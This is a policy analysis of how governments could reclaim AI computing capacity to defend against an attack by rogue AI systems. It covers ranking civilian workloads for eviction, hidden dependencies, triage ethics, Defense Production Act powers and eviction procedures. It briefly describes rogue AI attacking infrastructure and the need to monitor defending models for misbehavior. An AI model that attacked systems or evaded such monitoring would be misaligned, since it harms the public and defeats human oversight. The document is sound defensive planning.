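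In a shortage, an eviction that would otherwise be harmless can harm critical services. Suppose the government takes a developer's research chips, and the developer tries to rent others to carry on. It may be able to pay a great deal, as Anthropic did when it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data center and part of another. A small company that writes discharge summaries for hospitals can't match that, and it may lose its chips when its contract ends. The hospitals would then lose the tool, even though the government took only research chips.

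The same thing can happen within one company. Google uses some of its AI chips for advertising and rents others to cloud customers. If an order specifies only a number of chips, Google might protect its advertising revenue and give up chips that serve a bank. To prevent both problems, the order has to name the work that must stop and forbid the owner from restarting it on somebody else's chips.

Officials could also relieve the shortage with some of the capacity they take. If they stopped research running on 3.1 million H100-equivalents and defense needed only 2.5 million, the remaining 600,000 could go to critical services whose providers had lost capacity in the attack.

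### Research that defenders would need

The most serious objection to taking research capacity is that defenders may need it for research. If AI systems were attacking, defenders would want to study how those systems behave, adapt their own models to detect them, and check that the defending models can be trusted. AI developers already have the people for that work, and the software for it is already on the chips that an official would be planning to take.

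Much of this conflict goes away if the developers do the defensive work themselves. An order could require Anthropic to stop training its next commercial model and use the same chips to search for the attackers. This would also avoid having to adapt a model that another company had prepared for Nvidia's chips to run on Amazon's Trainium chips, which probably made up about half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by electrical power, at the end of 2025.

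Some research should still continue. When OpenAI moved its work to more secure systems in the summer of 2026, it put safety and alignment research first, and a government should probably do the same. Training a much better model from scratch is harder to justify, because it may take months and the crisis could be over by then. If officials expect a long conflict, they might keep one developer's training run going and stop the other four.

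Monitoring the defending models also takes capacity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its own models adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. If the government used all 3.1 million H100-equivalents for defensive agents and similar monitoring, about 2.6 million would run the agents and 0.5 million would monitor them for signs of misbehavior.

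## Ranking the workloads that remain

If taking accelerators from research, advertising and work that can wait doesn't free enough capacity, officials will have to take them from services that people are using and decide which services lose theirs first. The nearest precedent for that decision comes from a cloud company.

### Microsoft's priorities in March 2020

Demand for cloud services jumped when offices and schools closed at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 Microsoft announced that if any region ran short of capacity, it would give top priority to first responders, health and emergency services, critical government use, and the core functions of Teams, the meeting software that many people needed to work from home.

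The priority covered only new capacity. A hospital that wanted more servers would get them before a game studio did, but the studio would keep the servers it already had. A week later Microsoft said it had limited free offers and capped some resources for new subscribers, who could ask for more. It also made Teams check less often whether colleagues were online and show video at lower resolution. In seven regions, attempts to start new servers failed more often than usual, but the company reported no significant disruptions. There is no report that it evicted an existing customer.

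Some of the extra capacity came from Microsoft's own services. Xbox moved games out of busy data centers in Britain and Asia, and engineers spent a weekend rewriting the video-processing code, which made it ten times more efficient. Microsoft says an engineering manager, Jeremy Hollett, compiled a worldwide list of customers that provide life and safety services, including energy companies that supply hospitals, and recorded exactly which cloud services each one used. The company automatically approved these customers' requests for more capacity.

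So a cloud company can identify many of its critical customers during an emergency, at least those that buy from it directly. Otherwise the case is a weak guide to eviction, because Microsoft was installing new servers around the clock and the shortage was mostly of ordinary computing. All these accounts of the case also come from Microsoft itself.

### The ranking rule

Officials can rank existing workloads by harm per accelerator-hour, which is the harm that evicting a workload would do in an hour divided by the number of accelerators it would free. They then evict workloads, starting with the lowest figure, until they have enough accelerators.

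Suppose officials need 600 accelerators and have six workloads to choose from. The table measures harm in invented points, each standing for a dollar of loss. Officials have also assigned points to deaths so they can put everything in one list.

| Workload | Accelerators | Harm per hour | Harm per accelerator-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping chatbot | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| Meeting transcription | 200 | 400 | 2 |
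| Coding assistant | 300 | 900 | 3 |
| Benefits document reader | 100 | 500 | 5 |
| Fraud screening | 50 | 2,500 | 50 |
| Ambulance-call assistant | 20 | 4,000 | 200 |

Under the rule, capacity comes from the chatbot and the transcription service. This frees exactly 600 accelerators and causes 800 points of harm an hour, and no other combination that frees 600 causes less.

Dividing by accelerators matters because ranking services by total harm alone tends to put small ones first for eviction, even though they free few accelerators. If officials needed 900 accelerators and started with the lowest totals, they would evict the benefits reader before the coding assistant. But the reader frees only 100 accelerators, so they would have to evict the coding assistant as well, and the harm would be 2,200 points an hour. Under the rule, they would evict only the coding assistant, and the harm would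 be 1,700 points an hour.

The rule can take too much when workloads are all-or-nothing. If officials needed 700 accelerators, following the rule would mean taking the first three workloads, which is 200 accelerators more than necessary, at a cost of 1,700 points. Leaving the transcription service running would free exactly 700 at a cost of 1,300 points. Officials should therefore check at the end whether they can give anything back. Most AI services can give up part of their capacity, so this is usually a small problem.

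The order also changes over time. Because a benefits office's backlog keeps growing, a reader that ranks fourth from the bottom in the first week might rank higher after a month. Officials should recalculate the list regularly and may need to return some accelerators and take others.

### When one workload depends on another

Now suppose the ambulance-call assistant, which warns dispatchers when a caller is probably describing a cardiac arrest, uses the meeting transcription service to turn speech into text. The ambulance service bought the assistant as a single product and doesn't know it depends on the transcription service. Officials who follow the table will evict the transcription service, which will also disable the ambulance assistant. The harm will be 4,800 points an hour, six times what they expected.

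The harm of evicting the transcription service is really 4,400 points an hour, or 22 per accelerator-hour, so it should come after the benefits reader. Officials would do better to take the chatbot and 200 of the coding assistant's accelerators, which would cause 1,000 points of harm. If ambulance calls need only two of the transcription service's 200 accelerators, and the provider can separate them, officials could do better still by taking the other 198 and two from the coding assistant. The harm would then be 802 points, almost as low as in the original plan.

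Texas made this kind of mistake with electricity in February 2021. Extreme cold disabled many power plants, and the grid operator ordered power cuts that lasted nearly three days. At their worst, the cuts exceeded a quarter of the state's record winter demand. More than 4.5 million people lost power. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

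Local utilities had planned to spare critical customers such as hospitals and police stations. But FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) found that most of the gas production and processing sites it surveyed were not on the protected lists. When utilities cut power to gas sites, less gas reached gas-fired power plants, which worsened the power shortage the cuts were meant to relieve.

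The inquiry couldn't determine how much this mattered, because the weather was also knocking out power to gas sites. Problems with gas supply caused 27% of the failures at power plants across Texas and neighboring states, and frozen equipment caused 44%. The power cuts can explain only part of the 27%, because gas wells were freezing too.

The mistake was easy to make because no single organization saw the whole chain. The grid operator decided how much power to cut, the local utilities decided where, and the operator didn't foresee that the cuts would reach gas sites. A government that demanded a number of accelerators and let cloud companies choose where to take them from would be in a similar position. In a neighboring grid, two utilities contacted gas companies during the emergency and either spared them or made sure they had their own generators. An official could likewise ask each company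 at the top of the eviction list which other services would stop if it lost its computing capacity.

Texas has since required a map of its electricity supply chain, updated yearly. Under the same law, a gas site can count as critical only if it is prepared to operate in severe weather. Officials could apply a similar condition to AI, because protecting accelerators for a hospital does little good if the attackers have already shut down its network.

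California had nearly overlooked a similar dependency twenty years earlier, when choosing which customers to spare from power cuts. In May 2001 a state commissioner, Carl Wood, said refineries were "not essential-use customers" (de Rouffignac, *California does not exempt refineries from electrical blackouts*, 2001). The California Public Utilities Commission gave refineries an immediate interim exemption after the governor wrote to it in June, because so much else depends on fuel.

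### Germany's plan for gas cut-offs

All these calculations need good data, which German officials found they lacked when they were preparing for a severe gas shortage in 2022. Companies repeatedly asked for a list of who would lose gas first, but the energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, refused to draw one up and prepared criteria instead. It said the right decision would depend on the weather, the gas in storage, the needs of other European countries and how much gas people had already saved.

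The regulator's later plan, *Bundeslastverteilung in der Praxis* (Bundesnetzagentur, 2023), starts with measures that need little information. Releasing stored gas could give the regulator 72 hours or more. It would then order larger users to cut consumption by the same percentage from the previous week's level, exempting protected customers and cases where a cut would endanger life. It would send individual orders to the 2,500 largest users only after that. These orders would reflect each user's circumstances, such as how easily others could replace its products, and might cut off some users' gas entirely.

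For a finer ranking, the regulator wanted to know which factories relied on each other's products and which goods Germany could import. It had neither this information nor the technical resources to process it. It also didn't think any fixed weighting of its criteria would always be right.

Equal percentage cuts cause a lot of harm in the six-workload example if nobody is exempt. To free 600 of the 1,070 accelerators, every service would lose 56%, and if harm rises in proportion, the total is about 4,900 points an hour. Exempting only fraud screening and the ambulance assistant reduces the total to 1,320. That is still worse than the 800 points under the ranking rule, but officials need to identify only two services instead of estimating the harm from all six. The actual harm might be lower, because each provider could choose to cut its least important work. The hidden dependency would still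 be a danger, since the transcription service might drop the ambulance calls without realizing what they were.

Exempting a whole category of customer is cruder than ranking workloads. According to a Bundestag document, both protected and unprotected gas customers can have vital needs, and the regulator's plan includes possible "comfort" cuts for protected customers. Likewise, a hospital's exemption should cover AI used for discharge summaries but not a chatbot that advertises cosmetic surgery.

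Germany got through the following winter without using its plan, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked. Still, the plan's sequence suits an official with little time. It starts with equal cuts and a few exemptions, then moves to a finer ranking as better information comes in.

### Whose harm counts for more

The points in the table depend on moral choices, such as how many dollars of fraud are as bad as one death. Doctors and philosophers have debated similar choices in medical triage, or deciding who gets treatment when there isn't enough for everyone.

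Suppose the attack worsens and officials can leave only 100 accelerators with the six services. The ambulance assistant now does its own transcription, and 100 of the coding assistant's 300 accelerators serve engineers who are repairing software for hospitals and water plants. Four principles from the triage literature would divide the 100 accelerators differently from the ranking rule.

| Principle | Who keeps the 100 accelerators |
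|---|---|
| The ranking rule | Ambulance assistant 20, fraud screening 50, benefits reader 30 |
| Most lives saved | Ambulance assistant 20, engineers 80 |
| Equal chances | The winners of a lottery, or about 9% of each service |
| Worst off first | Benefits reader 100, if "worst off" means poorest |
| Those who keep others alive first | Engineers 100 |

Saving the most lives has the widest support. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues recommended it in a 2020 *New England Journal of Medicine* article on pandemic rationing, which *Lottery or Triage?* describes as widely cited. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that numbers matter because each person counts equally, so more people count for more. *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* uses his argument to decide how many ventilators each hospital should get, and *Beyond Individual Triage* does much the same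 for regions. Allocating resources among hospitals or regions is closer to an official's problem than choosing between two patients.

Fraud screening drops from second place to receiving no accelerators under this principle because it saves money rather than lives. The engineers get 80 accelerators only if their repairs prevent deaths, and officials would find that hard to estimate. Officials would also have to decide whether to count lives or years of life, as *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* points out.

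The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that if you can save either one person or five, the numbers alone give you no reason to choose the five, and that tossing a coin gives everyone an equal chance. Frances Kamm objected that a coin toss treats one against five the same as one against one, as if the other four people made no difference. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that his view also leads to inconsistent choices.

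A lottery is easier to defend when the claims are about equal. Emanuel and colleagues recommended one for patients with similar prognoses, and preferred it to first-come, first-served. Officials could use one to choose among twenty similar clinics. Dividing capacity into equal shares works less well, because the ambulance assistant would get fewer than two of the 20 accelerators it needs. Services could also take turns. A benefits office could read its documents during a three-hour turn every day, but the ambulance assistant couldn't wait for a turn because cardiac arrests happen at all hours.

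Giving priority to the worst off usually means treating the sickest patients first. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* bases this principle on empathy and human dignity. With AI services, it is less clear who is worst off. A caller in cardiac arrest is worse off this hour than anyone else, but a family that has gone without income for weeks may have had a harder life. The ranking rule tends to neglect the family, whose losses are small in dollars. Officials could give those losses extra weight, but they would have to multiply them by more than ten to rank the benefits reader above fraud screening.

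The fourth principle favors people who can help others. Emanuel and colleagues gave health workers priority for this reason, according to *Ethical factors determining ECMO allocation during the COVID-19 pandemic*. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) applies the same idea to places. Its top tier consists of energy sites that keep the rest of the system running. The second tier includes major hospitals, and the third includes water treatment, ambulance control rooms and data centers that are vital to essential services.

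The fourth principle is a sensible precaution because officials won't know every dependency. If they did, their estimate for the engineers' tool would already include any deaths at the hospitals the engineers support, and the principle would be unnecessary. But the principle is easy to abuse, because almost any company can argue that something important depends on it.

Evicting workloads that are already running raises a further problem, which Microsoft avoided by rationing only new capacity. Emanuel and colleagues accepted taking a ventilator from one patient to save another with better prospects. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* cites the opposing view, that this is wrong whatever the outcome, and notes that the practice is unlawful in several European countries. The objection is weaker for most AI services because they can restart when the crisis ends.

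Officials could combine these principles by protecting the services that keep people alive, ranking the rest by harm, and using lotteries or equal cuts where the harm estimates are too close to rank. They would also need public support. Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016), in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, argue that a legitimate decision requires knowing what the public considers fair, as well as what ethicists recommend. A government could survey the public before a crisis, but it would have little time to do so during one.

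### Who should decide

Cloud companies could act fastest because they control the machines and know which accounts use them. But they would be tempted to protect their own products and biggest customers. Two companies might also set different priorities, so one clinic could keep its note-writing tool while another lost the same tool because it used a different provider.

Sector regulators know more about the services themselves. Under the British electricity code, a hospital needs the health department's support to join the protected list, and a bank needs the Treasury's. The health department can tell a trauma center from a clinic that could close for a week. It is less able to judge whether the clinic matters more than a bank's fraud screening, and it has little reason to rank any of its own hospitals low.

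A central authority can compare sectors. In an emergency, the Bundesnetzagentur would take over the distribution of gas throughout Germany. By March 2022 it had trained 65 specialists for its gas crisis team, who could work in shifts from a crisis center with its own electricity and water. But a central authority starts with the least detailed information and will face political pressure. According to another Bundestag document, consumer and other groups protested after the economy minister, Robert Habeck, publicly questioned whether households should always come before industry.

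The government could instead exempt critical services and hold an auction for the rest. Each provider would name the price at which it would give up its accelerators, and the government would accept the lowest offers. This would give providers a reason to reveal which of their work is worth least. In 2022 the European Commission likewise recommended voluntary and market-based gas savings before compulsory limits on industry.

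Suppose officials exempt the last three services in the first table and ask the other three for bids. If each bids its actual loss, the government buys out the chatbot and the transcription service, as under the ranking rule. But without the chatbot, the other two can supply only 500 of the 600 accelerators needed. If the chatbot's owner realized this, it could ask for almost any price, so the government would need a price ceiling and the power to compel a sale. Bids also leave out harm to third parties, so the transcription company would sell the accelerators behind the ambulance assistant at the same price as the rest.

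It is probably best for the central authority to set the target and the order across sectors, for regulators to certify critical services, and for companies to trace dependencies and choose the machines. An auction could help rank the remaining workloads, provided companies had filed their prices before the crisis.

### False claims, old lists and appeals

Once exemptions are available, many organizations will want one. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that during California's 2001 power crisis, about half of the electricity on the grid was already going to exempt customers, and thousands of businesses, including Universal Studios Hollywood, were trying to join them. Oil & Gas Journal's *California PUC allows business to apply for exemptions from blackouts* reports that sports stadiums asked for exemptions during events.

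The state invited businesses to apply and received 9,522 complete applications in about two weeks. It hired a consultant, Exponent, to score them. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Interim Opinion on Category M Exemptions from Rotating Outages* (2001), the score depended on how severe the harm from an outage would be, how likely it was and how many people it would affect. Exponent interviewed applicants whose scores were very different from those of similar businesses, and individually reviewed the 2,000 with the highest scores. The commission exempted 404, about 4% of the total, and required them to confirm their answers under penalty of perjury.

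Some applicants apparently understated their risks. A panel of non-applicants from the industries concerned thought nursing homes and dialysis centers faced the greatest danger, yet many of these facilities had given answers that led to low scores. Exponent suggested that they might have feared legal liability if they admitted how dangerous an outage would be. An official ranking AI workloads who checks only for exaggeration would miss such cases. The commission later exempted every state-licensed nursing home, so these homes no longer had to describe their own risks.

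Each exemption leaves fewer customers to share the cuts. California required each utility to keep at least 40% of its load available for rotating outages. At the utility PG&E, according to the California Public Utilities Commission, exempting small hospitals reduced the available share from 51% to 46.4%, and exempting nursing homes too would reduce it to 40.6%. Most of the load removed presumably belonged to the facilities' neighbors on the same circuits. In Texas, so many circuits were protected or reserved for automatic emergency cuts that utilities struggled to rotate outages among the rest, and some people had no power for four days.

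AI providers could protect critical users more precisely, because separating requests is easier than rewiring a street. Britain also requires protected sites to cut their electricity use to what their critical function needs and to keep records of it. An AI provider could check protected accounts similarly by counting requests without reading them. If a hospital's discharge-summary account tripled its traffic on the day the exemptions took effect, someone was probably using it for other work.

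A percentage cut can also reward waste, because a company that used more last week may keep more this week. The German plan addresses this by giving companies credit for gas they have already saved. Officials could do the same for AI users who cut back early in the crisis.

Lists of protected customers soon go out of date. British network operators ask protected sites to confirm their details every two years, and can remove those that don't reply. Two years is too long for AI, because hospitals are adopting it so quickly. Customers may also wrongly believe they are covered. Some Californian businesses assumed they were safe because they shared a circuit with a hospital, although utilities often rearranged circuits. A clinic could wrongly assume it is protected because it shares an AI provider with a hospital.

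California let its special exemptions expire after two years, partly so that businesses would still have a reason to prepare for outages. Exemptions for AI services could also expire unless the service showed that it had tested its fallback.

Small institutions are the most likely to be left off the list because they don't know they need to apply. In Britain, National Grid says exemptions from power cuts aren't automatic, and even households on its register of vulnerable customers would lose power when their turn came. A small clinic that relies on a free chatbot account is unlikely to apply. The chatbot's provider could offer any licensed clinic a protected account with a modest usage limit and require no further application. This should use little capacity, since even hospital note-writing needs few accelerators.

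Even an accurate list is useless if operators can't apply it in time. The British grid operator, NESO, found that when it had to cut 20% to 40% of demand quickly, it couldn't use the arrangements that protect critical sites, even where doing so was technically possible. Britain has since added a procedure that can protect these sites if there is at least eight hours' warning. Providers of AI computing could load the list into their systems in advance, much as telephone networks already recognize priority calls from emergency officials.

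Officials will still make mistakes, so services that lose capacity need a quick way to appeal. In Britain, if a network operator rejects a site, the site can appeal to the energy department but stays off the list in the meantime. That may be acceptable before a crisis, but it would be dangerous for an ambulance service that had just lost its AI. California's rule is a better model. Water and sewage utilities could ask for their power back during an outage if public health required it, and the commission expected the electricity company to grant any request made in good faith. An AI provider could likewise restore a service's access first and let officials investigate the claim afterwards, with penalties for lying.

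For this to work, officials would need to keep some accelerators in reserve. In the original example, holding back 20 of the 600 would be enough to restore the whole ambulance assistant within minutes of the first call for help, provided its software was ready to run on them.

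## Issuing the orders and moving workloads off

Officials need the legal power to remove the workloads they have chosen, and a way to do it without disrupting the services they want to spare. The best documented power is the US Defense Production Act of 1950. Federal agencies use it routinely, mostly to buy military equipment, and Congress wrote it with factories in mind.

### Rated orders

Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to accept government orders and put them ahead of other work. These are called rated orders, and they have two levels. DO orders go ahead of all ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. The Pentagon's leadership reserves the DX level for a few programs.

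Suppose a cloud provider has 1,000 accelerators, all rented to ordinary customers. An agency places a DO order for 300, which the provider has to take from those customers. A second agency then orders 800. If this order is also DO, the provider must turn it down, because only 700 accelerators are left and the two orders rank equally. If it is DX, the provider must fill it, taking the remaining 700 from ordinary customers and 100 from the first agency.

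A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, which is too slow for a cyberattack. For emergencies that have already begun, the Commerce Department's rules allow a deadline as short as six hours. The company must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers. An AI developer that receives a rated order could therefore use it to get accelerators from its cloud provider.

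A 2012 executive order divides the president's power among departments by type of resource. Agriculture handles food, Energy handles fuel and electricity, Health and Human Services handles medical supplies, Transportation handles civil transport, and Defense handles water. Commerce handles everything else, which presumably includes accelerators. Commerce lets several other agencies, including Defense and Homeland Security, place rated orders themselves. Before anyone uses the power for a program, the Pentagon (for military programs) or Homeland Security (for most civilian ones) must find in writing that the program is necessary for national defense.

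The division of authority between the health and commerce departments could cause disputes over hospital software. The health department could argue that stroke-alert software is a medical resource, while Commerce controls the accelerators it runs on. The two departments should settle this before a crisis.

### Whether the Act is in force

On December 5, 2026, the Defense Production Act was in force but due to expire in six days. Congress has been extending it a few months at a time. The Act lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it in November through January 30, 2026, then extended it through September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date to December 11.

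Government funding runs out on the same day. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, says the most likely outcome is another stopgap lasting into February or March. That stopgap could also extend the Act, as the last one did, but only if Congress includes the extension.

If the Act lapsed during an attack, the government would lose its main power to place new rated orders. A few sections have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). These include one that protects companies from lawsuits for obeying orders, and one that lets competitors make emergency plans together under government supervision.

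According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the Act also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that includes the Gulf War. The first President Bush used older laws, including part of the Selective Service Act, to keep military orders moving. But that law covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces, so it is a doubtful basis for taking cloud services to defend hospitals and power companies.

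A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it would also limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit would hardly matter in an attack by rogue AI, since the president could declare a national emergency the same day. The bill passed its House committee 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August.

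### Whether the Act covers accelerators

Cloud services probably fall under the Act. Title I covers services and facilities as well as materials, and the Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, whether physical or "cyber-based". A government that rented accelerators to defend the power grid would have a good argument on both points. But there seems to be no public case of a rated order that pushed commercial customers off accelerators, so no court has tested that argument.

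The largest legal gap is capacity that companies keep for their own use. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may refuse a rated order for something it produces only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept orders up to roughly the amount it sold. Amazon rents out accelerators every day, so it couldn't refuse on this ground. Meta could probably refuse an order for the chips that choose its advertisements, if it has never rented them to anyone. Rated orders may therefore not reach some of the capacity that officials could take with the least harm.

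It is also unclear how much the government could take before the president had to make special findings. The Congressional Research Service says that before using Title I, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. But the Act's wording requires these findings only when the government wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. An order for one block of accelerators probably wouldn't need them, but an order for half the accelerators in the country might, if a court agreed that accelerator time is a "material". The president's lawyers should draft the findings in advance, because this would take very little work.

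H.R. 7688 would add a one-year limit to this kind of control, with a single extension of up to 180 days if the president tells Congress that the extension is essential (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

### A rated order doesn't decide who loses

The main defect of a rated order for this purpose is that it gives the government priority but lets the company decide which other customers lose capacity. The rules require the company to rearrange its other work only as far as necessary to fill the rated order on time, and they don't require it to spare hospitals.

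In the earlier example, the provider could free the 300 accelerators by evicting small firms that write discharge summaries and pay month by month, while still serving an advertising company with a five-year contract.

The government's rated orders for COVID-19 vaccines interrupted production of Tepezza, the only drug approved in the United States for thyroid eye disease. The disease pushes the eyes forward and can cause double vision or, in severe cases, loss of sight. Tepezza's maker, Horizon Therapeutics, relied on a contractor, Catalent, to fill the vials, and lost its production slots when Catalent needed its filling lines for the vaccines. On December 17, 2020, Horizon announced that it would soon run short of the drug.

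Because patients take Tepezza as eight infusions, three weeks apart, many were partway through treatment when the supply stopped. No official count of them seems to exist, but Horizon's accounts show that sales of the drug fell from about $344 million in the last quarter of 2020 to about $2 million in the first quarter of 2021. At a list price of roughly $340,000 for a full course, the missing sales come to about 1,000 courses. Some patients presumably caught up later, and some may have missed the period when the drug works best.

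The shortage lasted until April 2021. Horizon ended it mainly by getting more vials out of each production slot, after the Food and Drug Administration gave the required approval in March. Horizon later bought its own filling plant in Ireland.

No official seems to have weighed Tepezza against the other drugs that Catalent filled. The vaccine orders were almost certainly worth the harm, since vaccines were saving many thousands of lives, but that doesn't mean Tepezza was the right product to displace. Horizon also had little stock to cover the interruption, and demand had been higher than it expected. AI services are worse off because a provider can't store next week's answers. But a provider can move a critical customer to different accelerators within hours, while a drug company may need months and a regulator's approval to switch filling lines.

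Officials could use the ratings to protect critical services, though nobody appears to have tried this with computing. Since national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, an agency could place a DO order for the few accelerators that a group of hospitals needs. The provider would then have to refuse any later DO order that interfered with the hospitals' order. A DX order would still override it, so the government would have to keep its own defense orders at the DO level or exempt the hospitals in writing.

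### Allocation, and a British alternative

Title I also contains a stronger power to allocate materials, services and facilities. The Commerce Department's rules describe three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet. A directive makes it do or stop doing something, such as diverting a facility from one purpose to another. An allotment limits how much of a material, service or facility it may devote to a particular use.

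The plan in the previous sections needs a directive. It could require Google to stop a named training run, hand over the accelerators, leave maps and translation alone, and not restart the run on rented chips. The exception for capacity that a company keeps for its own use should not apply to a directive, because that exception concerns rated orders.

The government has much less practice with allocation than with rated orders. In the best-known recent case, in April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued an order to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country. That order only had to stop shipments at the border, which is much simpler than moving workloads out of a data center.

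The rules also make it harder to start with the capacity whose loss would do the least harm. Under them, Commerce should use allocation only when rated orders would fail or would severely disrupt the economy, and it should spread the burden fairly, so that no company gives up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Five AI developers who lost all their research capacity while other companies lost nothing would surely complain. The government could reply that research isn't a share of any market, since no outside customer buys it, but it would be better to change the rule beforehand than to argue about it during an attack.

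The president can't seize the data centers under the Act. The original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman couldn't take over the steel mills without a law that allowed it.

British ministers could go further, because Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations that requisition property, with or without compensation. The emergencies it covers include serious disruption to communications, health services or the supply of money, so a large cyberattack would probably qualify. The regulations have to be necessary and proportionate. They lapse within days unless Parliament approves them, and ministers have to make them again after 30 days. Ministers could specify which accelerators to take and which services to spare.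 But no government has used these powers, even in the COVID-19 pandemic, whereas US officials know their own narrower law well.

### Who pays for the damage

A cloud provider that fills a rated order gets its normal price. Its displaced customers can't successfully sue it, because the Act protects companies from damages for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

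A lawsuit by Eastern Air Lines tested this protection after the Vietnam War. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas had delivered dozens of Eastern's jets late, partly because military orders came first, and a jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million. An appeals court overturned the award in 1976. It held that the Act could excuse the delays even where officials had pressed for priority informally, without a written rating.

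The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the Act gives companies a defense in court but does not promise that the government will cover their losses. It refused to make the government reimburse the makers of the herbicide Agent Orange, who had supplied it under compulsory orders and later settled with sick veterans. A provider whose customers are mostly abroad may worry about this limit, because a foreign court might not accept an American order as an excuse.

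The displaced customers may not get anything from the government either. In the First World War, the government took a steel company's whole output for 1918, and a firm called Omnia lost a contract to buy some of that steel cheaply. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that Omnia's loss was a side effect of the order and that the government owed the firm nothing. But in 1931 the Court awarded compensation to a paper mill at Niagara Falls that had lost its water when the government took the local power supply, because the mill had a property right to the water itself.

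A hospital that buys note-writing software looks more like Omnia, while an AI developer with a long lease on particular machines looks more like the paper mill. If courts saw it that way, the government would compensate the large developer but not the hospital, the reverse of what most people would think fair. Congress could fix this by creating a fund to compensate critical services that lose capacity, which might also make hospitals more willing to report honestly how much they would lose if evicted.

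The immunity that comes with a rated order makes providers' choices about whom to evict worse, because they no longer have to consider a lawsuit if they cut off a hospital. Officials can't count on the fear of damages to protect anyone, so they should name the protected services in the order.

### Moving a workload off

An order can take effect in a minute, but moving workloads off in an orderly way takes longer. The move has six steps, and skipping any of them causes a particular kind of damage.

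| Step | What the provider does | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tells customers what will stop and when | Jobs die halfway, and staff learn of it from an error message |
| Saving data | Copies unfinished work and customized models to storage that stays in place | Customers have nothing to restart from |
| Switch to fallback | Keeps the old service running while customers change over | Staff discover that the fallback doesn't work when it is all they have |
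| Reserved minimum | Holds back enough accelerators for critical users | A hospital goes down with everyone else on the same chips |
| Check for failures | Turns the service off briefly, then on again | Hidden dependencies turn into emergencies |
| Route back | Suspends contracts and keeps the software ready | A temporary loss becomes a permanent one |

How much notice to give depends on the job. A training run needs only enough time to save its progress. Suppose a run on 50,000 accelerators saves a copy every three hours. If the provider stops it without warning, it loses an hour and a half of work on average, or 75,000 accelerator-hours. A few minutes' notice would avoid nearly all of that loss. A hospital needs much longer, because someone has to tell the night shift and find the paper forms. Giving notice also warns the attacker, who may be reading the emails that announce the shutdown.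 Officials could tell customers when their service will stop without saying what the accelerators will be used for.

If a provider moves all its customers to one smaller model at the same time, the model may fail under the combined load, even though each customer has already tested it successfully. The provider should move customers in batches and check that the model is handling the load before moving the next batch.

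The brief shutdown is the easiest way to find dependencies that nobody listed. Before software companies retire an old product, they already switch it off for a few minutes, see who complains, and switch it back on. In the earlier example, 15 minutes without the transcription service would have revealed that the ambulance assistant depended on it. The ambulance dispatchers and every other emergency service that might be affected would need a warning first. The provider should run the test when people are using the services.

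Suppose a company writes discharge summaries for 40 hospitals on 50 accelerators and has 24 hours to give up 45 of them. In the first two hours it tells the hospitals and saves its customized model. By the eighth hour, doctors on ordinary wards are writing their own summaries, and the five accelerators the company will keep are serving emergency departments. In the tenth hour the company shuts off the other 45 for 15 minutes as a test. Two hospitals report that their pharmacy software, which reads the summaries to check prescriptions, has stopped. The company arranges for the five accelerators to serve those two pharmacies as well, repeats the test, and hands over the other 45 half a day before the deadline.

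In a fast attack, officials may have one hour instead of 24. They should still keep the reserved minimum and save data, because the harm from skipping those steps is the hardest to undo. Instead of running the trial shutdown, they could hold back a few extra accelerators and restore any critical service whose operator calls for help. Customers could then finish switching to their fallbacks after the eviction, though this would cause some confusion.

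Bringing customers back to AI services needs as much care as taking them off. First, someone has to erase the defense work from the machines and check that the attackers haven't tampered with them. Providers should then readmit customers in stages, starting with the services where the harm is growing fastest, because thousands returning at once could create the kind of backlog that prolonged Amazon's October 2025 outage. The order should also say from the start that contracts are suspended, not canceled, so that a small company doesn't lose its place to a customer who pays more.

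### Agreements made before the crisis

All of this would go more smoothly if the owners had agreed to it in advance. American airlines have had such an agreement with the Pentagon since the early 1950s. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines promise aircraft and crews for military emergencies in return for a share of the Pentagon's peacetime transport business.

The fleet has three stages, for a regional crisis, a major war and national mobilization, and each calls up more aircraft than the one before. The military decides where the aircraft go, but the airlines still operate them with their own crews.

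The Pentagon has activated the fleet three times, for the Gulf War, the Iraq war in 2003 and the evacuation of Afghanistan. On August 22, 2021, it called up 18 aircraft from six airlines under the first stage. United supplied four, Hawaiian supplied two, and American, Atlas, Delta and Omni supplied three each. These aircraft carried evacuees onward from bases in safer countries, not from Kabul itself, which freed military aircraft for the dangerous part of the route. The Pentagon expected little effect on ordinary flights.

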